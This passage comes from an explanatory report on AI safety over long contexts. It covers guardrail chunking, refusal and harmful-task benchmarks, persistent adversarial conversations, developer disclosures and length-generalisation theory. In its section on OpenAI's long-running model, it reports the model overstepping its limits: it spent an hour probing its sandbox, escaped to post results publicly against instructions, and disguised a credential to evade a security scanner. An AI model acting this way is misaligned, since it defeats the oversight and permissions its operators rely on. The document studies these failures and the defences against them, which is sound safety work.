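Developers can reduce the problem without retraining by splitting a long input into chunks about as short as the benchmark texts, running the guardrail on each, and flagging the whole input if any chunk looks unsafe. Chen and colleagues tested this on six models. On 32,768-word inputs, using 256-word chunks raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 40.2 to 78.1. Without chunking, the models scored 82.7 on 256-word inputs.

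Flagging an input when any chunk looks unsafe is another way of taking a maximum, and it carries the same risk of false alarms. An input of 32,768 words contains 128 chunks of 256 words. If the guardrail wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, independently, it would flag 72% of harmless inputs of this length.

The benchmark probably understates this risk. Before using the Wikipedia passages as filler, Chen and colleagues removed every passage that any of a group of guardrail models had labelled unsafe. This kept the filler harmless but also removed the passages most likely to trigger false alarms when the guardrail reads them in short chunks. More than half of the benchmark's inputs are also harmful, while nearly all inputs in ordinary use are harmless, so the same rate of false alarms would lower precision far more in ordinary use.

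A version of the method that varies chunk size with input length also improved F1 scores by 12 to 24 points with conversations, code and Chinese text as filler, so the gain isn't limited to Wikipedia passages. But the benchmarks contain short texts that are harmful by themselves. Chunking could miss a request that is recognizably harmful only when the guardrail reads two distant parts together.

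## Refusals and unsafe actions in long contexts and long agent runs

A language model can comply with a harmful request, refuse it, or try and fail. If an agent completes half as many harmful tasks when its input is long, it may have become more cautious or just worse at all tasks. A loss of ability isn't a safety gain, because the ability may return with a shorter prompt or a better model.

### Pairing harmful tasks with harmless ones

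To tell the two explanations apart, testers pair each harmful task with a harmless one of about equal difficulty, and record refusals and completed work separately. An agent that attempts a harmful task should do about as well on it as on the harmless one. As a rough guide, then,

harmful score ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × harmless score

where each score is the share of the work that the agent completes. In this invented example, three agents behave identically on short inputs and then change in different ways:

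| Input and agent | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short input, all three agents | 10% | 80% | 72% |
| Long input, more cautious agent | 55% | 80% | 36% |
| Long input, less able agent | 10% | 40% | 36% |
| Long input, less able and less cautious agent | 0% | 36% | 36% |

Only the first agent has become safer, even though the harmful score halves in all three cases. The third no longer refuses at all, and would do more harm than before if its ability recovered. A test that reported only the harmful score would show the same improvement for all three.

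### Four agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

*When Refusals Fail* applies this control to AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account, to carry out multi-step tasks. The harmful tasks fall into eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. The paper tests GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast. In the main experiment, the researchers added random tokens after the task description. They used a language model to judge whether the agent had refused, and a fixed rubric to score how much of the task it had completed.

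GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of padding. Its score on harmless tasks also fell, from about 80% to 40%. The formula above predicts a score on harmful tasks of 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% without padding and 0.60 × 0.40 = 24% with it, which is about the threefold fall the researchers found. The extra refusals alone would have cut the score by 37% and the loss of ability alone by 50%, so the loss of ability contributed more.

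The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered the extra refusals. The model refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, although its ability had declined further.

Grok 4 Fast refused less often as the padding grew. The abstract gives a fall from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the results section describes the final rate as half the original 80%, or about 40%. At that length, Grok's score on harmless tasks had also dropped to zero, although its advertised context window was 2 million tokens. Because it could no longer do the tasks, it would be misleading to call it more dangerous based on its refusal rate or safer based on its score on harmful tasks.

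DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points on harmless tasks. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, its score on harmful tasks rose slightly, perhaps because it refused a little less often. This rise is more worrying than Grok's collapse because DeepSeek-V3.1 could still act. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens. The researchers tested it on harmless tasks only up to 10,000 tokens, so its ability at greater lengths was not measured.

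Some agents refused only after making one or more tool calls, by which time they could already have gathered information or taken an action. These late refusals were a small share of all refusals, but the share grew with longer padding, especially for Grok.

The effect of padding also depended on its type and position. GPT-4.1-nano kept more of its harmful score with passages of fiction or related Wikipedia articles than with random tokens. It did worst when the padding consisted of other tasks it was supposed to ignore. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok both lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task, which left the instructions close to where the agent began work.

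These figures may not generalise, for several reasons. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. This made agents less likely to fail because of poor planning, but performance on harder tasks might drop at shorter context lengths. There were only 44 such tasks, so a 5% refusal rate is about two tasks, although the researchers repeated each run at least three times. Real agents also accumulate tool outputs, code and their own earlier decisions rather than random tokens. Finally, GPT-4.1-nano judged the refusals of every model, including itself, except GPT-5. The researchers used a different judge for GPT-5 because GPT-4.1-nano missed refusals that offered a harmless alternative.

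### Do safety scores on short inputs predict those on long ones?

Padding unrelated to the request is a poor substitute for many real documents. For *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had crowd-workers collect web documents on topics such as fraud and self-harm, then write requests that might draw an unsafe answer based on the document. The benchmark has 1,543 cases averaging 5,424 words. The researchers tested 16 models on each request with and without its document.

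Every model gave fewer safe answers with the documents, but the scoring accounts for some of the difference. One safe answer was enough without a document, whereas with a document the model answered twice, once with the request at the beginning and once with it at the end, and both answers had to be safe. If a model gives a safe answer 80% of the time and its two answers are independent, both will be safe only 64% of the time, even if the document has no effect. Two answers to the same request tend to agree, so the real figure for such a model should lie between 64% and 80%.

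The third column below gives this lower figure for seven of the models.

| Model | Safe without document | Expected on the double test if unaffected, with independent answers | Safe with document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3% | 71.1% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 59.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 58.7% | 19.1% |
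| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6% | 30.9% | 25.9% |

The double test could explain most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's drop in safety, but not the steep drops in the small Qwen and Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B was almost 19 points safer than the larger Llama model without documents, but more than 12 points less safe when both had them.

How well a short test predicts the long one therefore depends on which models are compared. The published scores give a rank correlation of 0.73 across all 16 models, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation is 0.90 for the eight commercial models but only 0.10 for the eight open ones, so a buyer choosing among those open models would have learned almost nothing from the short scores about how they ranked on the long test. The exact values matter little, because the groups are small and newer models have replaced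 the ones tested.

The documents change the content of the input as well as its length. To separate these effects, Lu and colleagues replaced the documents for 400 requests with random words or unrelated documents of the same length. All four models in this test were least safe with the original documents. The content made much more difference to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini than to the two Llama models.

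They also built shorter versions of 200 long documents, taking the paragraphs most relevant to the harmful topic first. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that, while the Llama models kept getting less safe as they received more text. Length itself therefore seems to matter for the Llama models. For the GPT-4o models, a short passage on the harmful topic caused nearly all of the drop in safety, and a test with neutral padding would have missed most of that drop.

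People can also use long prompts deliberately to weaken a model's refusals, so results from ordinary documents may understate the risk.

### Failing to notice harm and failing to act on it

A model may give an unsafe answer because it overlooked the harmful part of a long text, or because it noticed that part and went along with it anyway. Another paper titled *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces LongSafetyBench, a multiple-choice benchmark built to distinguish these failures. A typical question has four answers, and the model's choice shows whether it misunderstood the task, didn't find the relevant information, recognised the danger but responded unsafely, or recognised the danger and responded safely.

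Harm awareness is the share of questions on which the model picks either of the last two answers, and the safe-response score is the share on which it picks the last one. Dividing the safe-response score by harm awareness gives the share of recognised dangers that the model handled safely. The table shows two models before and after Huang and colleagues trained them on long examples of safe behaviour.

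| Model | Harm awareness | Safe responses | Safe when aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% | 43.2% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 72.4% | 50.6% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 51.4% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 76.3% | 66.5% | 87% |

After training, Llama detected more of the dangers but responded no better to those it detected. Qwen improved at both, and most of its gain came from better responses. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that models missed more harmful sentences in longer lists, but they tested only detection. A model that passes their test might still respond unsafely to the harm it detects.

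Scores on short safety benchmarks were a poor guide to long-context safety here too. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest average of six models on two short benchmarks but the highest score on LongSafetyBench. InternLM2.5-7B had the highest average on the short benchmarks and the second-lowest score on LongSafetyBench. Six models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the short and long benchmarks differ in more than length.

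### Training on short or long examples of safe behaviour

Huang and colleagues also ran something close to a matched-length control. They made a short version of their training set by removing the long texts and keeping the questions and safe answers. They mixed each version with the same kind of general long-input training data, which was not specifically about safety. For comparison, they did the same with two existing sets of short safety examples, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

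| Safety examples in the extra training | Llama-3.1-8B, safe responses | Qwen2.5-7B, safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF, short | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails, short | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| Own examples, long texts removed | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Own examples, with long texts | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety training plus general long training isn't enough. The last two rows support this, since the models trained on long safety examples were ahead by 4.1 and 4.6 points. But the short version produced more than three-fifths of the total gain for both models, so most of what the models learned carried over to long inputs. The choice of examples mattered more than their length, since the existing short sets helped little or not at all.

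Even the remaining gap may not be entirely due to length. Some answers may make less sense without the text they refer to, which would make the short examples worse for training. The benchmark also has only about 1,000 questions, so a four-point difference is not very precise.

The models kept their gains when Huang and colleagues raised the test limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, four times the maximum in training. This is weaker evidence of length generalisation than the new limit suggests, because the average test input is 41,900 tokens long. Raising the limit restores text that the lower limit cut from the middle of longer inputs, but it doesn't lengthen inputs that already fit.

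### Conversations in which the user persists

Long conversations add another difficulty, because the user keeps responding to what the model does. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Their conversation depth counts messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 its 51st. These are the shares of replies that a safety classifier labelled safe:

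| Model | Medical request, replies 1 → 6 → 51 | Weapons request, replies 1 → 6 → 51 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% → 46% → 28% | 100% → 55% → 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% → 43% → 22% | 100% → 61% → 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 85% → 38% → 15% | 100% → 52% → 36% |

All three models had perfect first replies to the weapons request, but these did not predict what happened later. In the shorter experiment, the first-reply figures come from only 20 replies from each model for each request.

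In every case, two-thirds to three-quarters of the decline had happened by the sixth reply, and the rest came over the next 45 replies. If the number of tokens were the main cause, most of the decline should have come later.

*TAF-MED* (2026) found that a model's answers can become unsafe within a few turns. It tested 4,000 three-turn conversations in which the user declared an intention to treat themselves without a doctor. The share of unsafe answers was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. The risk at the second turn ranged from 21.5% to 79.9%, depending on the kind of follow-up question. A two-turn conversation is well within the lengths these models handle, so the new question must explain most of the change.

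First-turn results in *TAF-MED* were also unreliable for ranking models. One model gave fewer unsafe first answers than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%). But among conversations that began safely, it later gave an unsafe answer in 96.2%, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

The history of the conversation may still matter. Salmani and Lewis found that the simulated user's messages generally became safer over time, as scored by the classifier Llama Guard 4, while the model's replies kept getting less safe. They suggest that earlier concessions make further ones more likely, much as earlier errors made new ones more likely in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiments. But a follow-up message can look harmless by itself and still ask for the next part of something dangerous. Llama Guard 4 also misses many harmful texts, particularly long ones, as the last section showed. To isolate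 the effect of length, a tester could place the same harmful request after an equally long conversation about something harmless.

### What developers report about long conversations

OpenAI has reported similar failures in ordinary use. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI didn't include a failure rate.

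In late 2025, Anthropic measured how often its Claude models responded appropriately to messages about suicide and self-harm. The first column covers single messages with clear risk, and the second covers whole conversations. The third covers real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, which the tested model had to continue from the middle.

| Model | Single messages | Whole conversations | Continuing older conversations |
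|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The models score within two points of one another on single messages but differ by up to 30 points on whole conversations. Single-message scores were already near the maximum, so that test could show almost no improvement. The conversation test also sets a higher standard, because it checks whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers help without being overbearing, so the gap between the columns isn't due to length alone.

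The third test presents an earlier model's mistakes to the model as its own. Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of cases, so earlier bad answers don't always lead to more. Anthropic also checked for excessive caution, which would have raised the safety scores but made the models less useful. No model refused more than 0.075% of harmless single messages about these topics.

OpenAI built its own long-conversation test two months after its statement, and described it in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The test conversations were based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. That is a strong result if the test resembles the conversations in which safeguards had failed, but it is a developer's estimate on its own test.

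*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) examines requests that look ordinary unless they are read alongside what the user said earlier. After further training, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If they are relative changes, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

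Sometimes the warning signs are in an earlier conversation. For these cases, OpenAI has a model write short notes about serious risks, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations. In tests on ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes, which suggests that the notes didn't make ChatGPT noticeably worse at handling harmless requests.

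### OpenAI's long-running model

Agents can work for hours or days without a user, and their failures can be actions rather than answers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described what happened when staff began limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods.

In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, so it spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and submitted its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen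 the method and used it.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had solved its problem and tried to retrieve their private solutions from the evaluation system. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential. It wrote in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed these behaviours. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met such a restriction, so there was little to observe afterwards. Many safety controls also judged one action at a time, so each step in a sequence could look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome.

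OpenAI paused the model's internal use and made four main changes. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user decides whether to continue. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

To check the monitoring system, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. One was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. Another was a failed attempt to enter other employees' computing environments without a good reason. The model doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay, so a small set can't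 give a reliable failure rate. OpenAI restored limited access, and by the date of its report it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use.

### Did length cause the incidents?

A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to get around a restriction, even if its behaviour doesn't change as its context grows. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an agent that gives up after ten attempts succeeds about 1% of the time, while one that makes a thousand attempts succeeds about 63% of the time.

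This fits both incidents better than forgetting does. A model that had lost track of the Slack instruction might have tried to post on GitHub, but that wouldn't explain why it spent an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox. In the credential case, the model described the restriction it was evading, so it can't have forgotten the scanner. Earlier models stopped when they faced similar restrictions. The new model differed mainly in its persistence, combined with the skill to find a weakness and the freedom to keep looking.

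Length probably also contributed. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept the new model aligned for longer. This is the best evidence in the report that length itself has an effect, although OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't say which incidents the training would have prevented.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Better memory for instructions would help with forgetting, but a persistent agent also needs a secure sandbox and a monitor that can interrupt it. To measure the effect of length, a developer could present the moment when an agent meets a restriction twice, once after a long history and once after a short one with the same instructions and relevant facts. If the agent tried to evade the restriction equally often in both cases, the length of the history wouldn't be the cause. OpenAI's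 replay tested the new safeguards and didn't make this comparison.

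## What a length test can establish about a model's safety

Suppose an assistant refuses every harmful request in tests at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. These results are evidence about how it will behave at 200,000 tokens only if no other likely behaviour could pass the same tests and fail at that length. In related work on training, theorists have studied how long the examples must be before a perfect fit to them guarantees correct answers at every length.

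### Tasks for which long enough examples exist

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some tasks, an idealised learner that fits all inputs up to a sufficient length is also right on inputs up to twice that length. For each n, the learner considers transformers that have room for n tokens and give the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens. It picks one with nearly the lowest penalty, which rises with the number of layers, the size of the weights and the strength of attention between distant positions. For these tasks, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to n tokens whenever n is above some length N₀.

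The proof works by elimination. The penalty leaves only finitely many underlying procedures, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some finite length. For example, a procedure that counts correctly only up to ten is ruled out once the training inputs require it to count to eleven. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose every wrong procedure, only correct ones remain. The proof gives no value for N₀, and Huang and colleagues leave a practical bound on it as an open problem.

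Most of the tasks shown to be covered by the theorem can be solved by counting how many earlier tokens meet some condition and comparing the counts. The solution may use position only to pick out nearby tokens or to follow a repeating pattern. Such programs are written in C-RASP, a relative of the RASP-L language described earlier. Majority and Dyck-1 have C-RASP programs, but parity doesn't. Copying arbitrary strings and adding n-digit numbers also fall outside the theorem. For covered tasks, processing the second half of an input requires only a summary of the first half, whose size grows with the logarithm of the length, whereas copying requires every symbol. The theorem doesn't rule out success on tasks it doesn't cover. As an earlier section described, addition can extend to six times the training length with a specialised encoding.

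The theory predicted experimental results well. Huang and colleagues took 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks, found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. They trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. The models generalised on the 13 tasks and failed on the other four. However, the researchers chose training settings that worked up to length 100, so their choice used some information from beyond the training range.

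Ordinary training also differs from the idealised learner. It doesn't fit every possible input perfectly, and it doesn't include this penalty, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual way of setting initial weights has a similar effect.

### How long is long enough?

Izzo and colleagues quantified the required training length for small transformers. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) had already defined the minimum sufficient training length and bounded it for some C-RASP programs.

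Izzo and colleagues compare two transformers, which can stand for the trained model and a correct one. They show that for any long input, there is a short input that each transformer treats almost the same as the long one. If the two agree on all short inputs, they must therefore nearly agree on the long one. For example, a model whose output depends only on the share of ones in a string treats a string of 1,000 bits with 600 ones like a string of five bits with three ones. If the long string has 501 ones instead, no shorter string has exactly the same share, but one of moderate length comes close. The required length of the short inputs therefore depends on how much error is acceptable.

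For one-layer transformers, a sufficient training length grows no faster than

max( 2^(p/γ), L² · Δ⁷ · S⁶ · τ² / ε² )

In the first term, p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores. With p = 16, this term is 65,536 if the gap is 1 and about 4.3 billion if the gap is 0.5. Izzo and colleagues suspect that it may be larger than necessary. The second term depends on the acceptable error ε, the vocabulary size S, a measure L of the size of the weights, the period Δ of any repeating position pattern, and the number τ of recent tokens that attention can single out by position. Halving the acceptable error multiplies this term by four, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 64. The formula omits constant factors, so these figures only illustrate how fast it grows.

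In tests of one- and two-layer transformers on tasks such as averaging certain bits, the error beyond the training range levelled off as the test inputs got longer. It levelled off at a lower value when the training inputs had been longer. For a task like this, a test at a few times the training length may be a good guide to the error at much greater lengths.

A bound on average error requires long inputs to resemble short ones. Izzo and colleagues give a counterexample in which long inputs consist entirely of tokens that never occur in short ones. The change to new tokens could happen at any length, so no amount of shorter data would be enough to establish the bound. An assistant may face a milder version of this problem if some kinds of tool output or conversation appear only in long sessions.

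### Why there is no general formula

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no general formula can give a sufficient training length for transformers with two or more layers. Suppose a learner knows only that the correct rule has a C-RASP program of at most a certain size. There are finitely many such programs, so some training length is enough to tell all the different rules apart. But no algorithm can calculate that length, or even an upper bound on it, from the size limit.

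In their proof, Yang and colleagues turn any equation in whole numbers into a two-layer program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equation. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. With a general formula for sufficient length, one could therefore determine whether any given equation has a solution by checking all strings up to that length. Mathematicians proved decades ago that no algorithm can do this for every equation, so no such formula exists.

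Even a program that encodes a short equation may accept only enormous strings. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with positive y is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program that encodes this equation accepts some long string but rejects every string with fewer than about 3 × 10¹⁸ symbols, so tests on those shorter strings can't distinguish it from a program that rejects everything.

This result applies to transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. If they round inside attention too, as real hardware does, a sufficient length can be calculated, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the model. Yang and colleagues give the example of a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision that accepts a string only if it contains at least 2^p copies of the letter a. With 16 bits, it answers "no" to every string of up to 65,535 letters,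 just as a model that always answers "no" would.

Yang and colleagues assume that the learner sees every string up to the chosen length and fits all of them. Removing these advantages can't make a guarantee easier to obtain. But their results cover the worst case, and many individual tasks need a much shorter length. For one-layer programs, the bound of Chen, Ma and Li grows only polynomially with the largest constant in the program.

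Ordinary training can also fail on a task that the theorem of Huang and colleagues covers. Yang and colleagues give a C-RASP program for brackets nested at most four deep, but in the tests by Altabaa and colleagues, no model trained on up to 32 bracket pairs passed at 256. Either 32 pairs were too few or the training didn't find the right procedure. The theorem is about eventual success, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

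### Length and number of examples together

Henry and colleagues study transformers that round at every step of their computation and have no positional encoding. Their learner draws weights at random until it finds a set that fits the training data. They calculate a threshold length C from the sizes of the learned model and the smallest transformer known to do the task correctly. If the two models agree on every string up to length C, they agree on all strings. Different behaviours may look the same on strings shorter than C, so more short examples can't guarantee that the models agree on longer ones.

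In one of their test tasks, for example, the model has to say whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. No string shorter than 15 letters does, so a model that always answers "no" is right on all of them. Strings of 15 or more letters can expose this model, but random strings close to 15 letters long very rarely do. The table gives the chance that a random string contains all 15 letters, and the average number of random strings needed to find one that does.

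| String length | Chance that all 15 letters occur | Strings needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 15 | 0.0003% | About 335,000 |
| 30 | 9% | 11 |
| 45 | 48% | 2 |
| 75 | 92% | 1.1 |

Doubling the string length from 15 to 30 helps as much as using about 30,000 times as many strings. Beyond 45, extra length helps much less. Henry and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for their transformers, and they also saw it in experiments with ordinary training. Tasks that need a larger transformer required longer training strings, while the size of the model being trained had relatively little effect.

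The bounds are far too large to use. With 16-bit numbers and 64-dimensional attention heads, one of the two formulas for C contains a factor with more than 300 digits. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds predict rates of growth but don't yet give realistic lengths for particular models.

### From training data to tests

These theorems all concern training data, so applying them to tests is an inference. Part of that inference is simple logic, because a test can't tell two behaviours apart at lengths where they agree, as with the rival parity procedures described earlier. Testing slightly longer inputs may not help much. A tester who tried 300 random strings of length 15 would have less than one chance in a thousand of catching the model that always outputs "no".

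It is less certain that a real assistant contains a fault of this kind. The theorems show that such faults are possible within a class of models, but not how often training produces them.

The positive results are harder to apply. A tester who wanted to use Henry and colleagues' threshold as a guarantee would have to check every input up to that length, and would need a small transformer that defines the correct answer for each one. Nobody has such a definition of safe behaviour for an assistant.

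In practice, testers sample a few inputs at each length and estimate how often the system fails. This estimate assumes that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones, which the theorems can't establish.

### How many runs at each length?

Even a perfect score on a sample leaves room for failures. If a system fails with probability f on each independent run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

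f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1.0%, close to the rule of thumb 3/n. If the tester spread those runs evenly over ten length bands, each band has only 30 runs and a limit of 9.5%. The 1% limit applies to the average over the ten bands, so it is consistent with a system that never fails in nine bands and fails almost one time in ten in the longest.

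To bring the limit down to 1% in every band, the tester needs 299 clean runs in each, or about 3,000 in total. A limit of 0.1% takes about 30,000 runs in total. Each of these limits applies to one band at a time. For all ten to hold at once with 95% confidence, a simple correction is to set each limit at 99.5% confidence, which raises the limit for 30 clean runs from 9.5% to 16%.

Repeating a scenario provides less evidence than running a different one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ten runs of one task would therefore have revealed little about the others. If safety failures depend on the scenario in the same way, 30 scenarios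 run ten times each provide evidence closer to that of 30 independent runs than 300.

The limit also applies only to the kind of requests in the sample. An attacker who can try many wordings and choose the length will look for the worst case. Even with ordinary users, a 1% limit allows up to 10,000 failures per million risky requests, which may be too many. Sampling is a poor way to rule out rare disasters at any length, so developers need other safeguards against them.

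### When there are too few long tasks

Testers may not have enough cases to sample at the greatest lengths. METR measures agents by their time horizon. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

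In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026).

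By the formula above, a model that solved all five of the longest tasks could still fail on up to 45% of tasks like them. METR usually runs each task six times, but repeat runs don't increase the number of different tasks. METR tried to extend the range in its January 2026 update, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In its March 2026 analysis, fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

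METR has since added much longer tasks, so the 16-hour limit applies to the earlier set. In the title of its November 2026 update, METR warns that capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

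The update also includes open-ended tasks, which are harder to score. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Safety in long agent runs is also hard to score, because people may disagree about whether an agent exceeded its instructions over a week of work.

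METR's time horizons measure tasks by human working time, which is different from token length. METR stresses that a time horizon is not the time an agent can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Searching for facts in a text of 10 million words isn't a long task in METR's sense, because many people could split the work and do it at the same time. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may therefore never have been tested on a prompt of a million tokens, and an agent that handles such a prompt well may still be unable to do a day's work.

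A time horizon also measures ability at a success rate too low for a safeguard. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Does the cause of a failure matter?

Only the total failure rate at the lengths people use seems to matter when deciding whether to release a system. If an assistant helps with 8% of harmful requests at 100,000 tokens, the harm to victims is the same whether long inputs are inherently hard or the training data were too short. Splitting the failures into intrinsic difficulty and an extrapolation gap, as described earlier, can make a serious problem look minor. A developer might report a small extrapolation gap for a classifier that misses half of all long attacks, because a control trained on long inputs misses nearly as many.

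The cause of a failure affects which remedy the developer should choose. Training on longer inputs worked for the Gemini probes, but if the control had failed too, the developer would have needed a different classifier design or shorter inputs. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI mainly needed a stronger sandbox and better monitoring. A length cap limits the damage whatever the cause, but it also stops people from using the model for long tasks.

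The cause of a failure can also matter to a release decision if some lengths in use are too expensive to test. If an agent makes unsafe moves at a constant rate per step, a developer can estimate the risk over 1,000 steps from results at 100. But if the agent behaves differently once its context passes some unfamiliar length, results at 100 steps don't help with that estimate. The developer therefore needs evidence about the cause to extrapolate a failure curve, but needs only the total failure rate if the tests cover every length in use.

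It makes sense for a developer to measure the total failure rate at each length in use before running matched-length controls. If none of the rates is unacceptable, the developer has little reason to run the controls. If one is, the developer can concentrate them on that length.

### Can small models tell us about frontier systems?

Much of the evidence that short tests can mislead comes from small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks. A frontier model, however, may have been trained on similar tasks at the test length, and it can write out its reasoning or run a program. Small models' failure rates on parity or bracket matching therefore can't be used to estimate how often a frontier model will mishandle a harmful request. Likewise, an encoding that helps a small model add long numbers may do nothing for refusals.

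The small experiments are more useful as counterexamples. Researchers have trained many models that score perfectly at short lengths but do poorly at longer ones, so a perfect score at short lengths doesn't guarantee good performance at longer ones. Someone who thinks frontier models are an exception needs evidence from frontier models. Greater size alone isn't a convincing reason. Yang and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on 15-digit addition and all failed at 20 digits, and Anil and colleagues found similar failures at 64 billion parameters. But today's models differ from those in much more than size, so the old results don't settle the question for them.

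The strength of the objection depends on the part of the system. A probe is a small model that learns one task from a limited set of mostly short examples, so it closely resembles the models in the synthetic experiments, and the Gemini probes failed in much the same way. A large model's refusals come from far more varied training, so direct tests on long inputs are much better evidence about them than any analogy with small transformers.

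### An evaluation plan for one assistant

The company and figures in this example are invented. The company's customer-service staff use an assistant that reads customers' files, answers questions, sends emails and issues refunds. A probe screens the assistant's inputs, and the model's training to refuse is a second safeguard. The company wants to know how long it can safely let sessions run.

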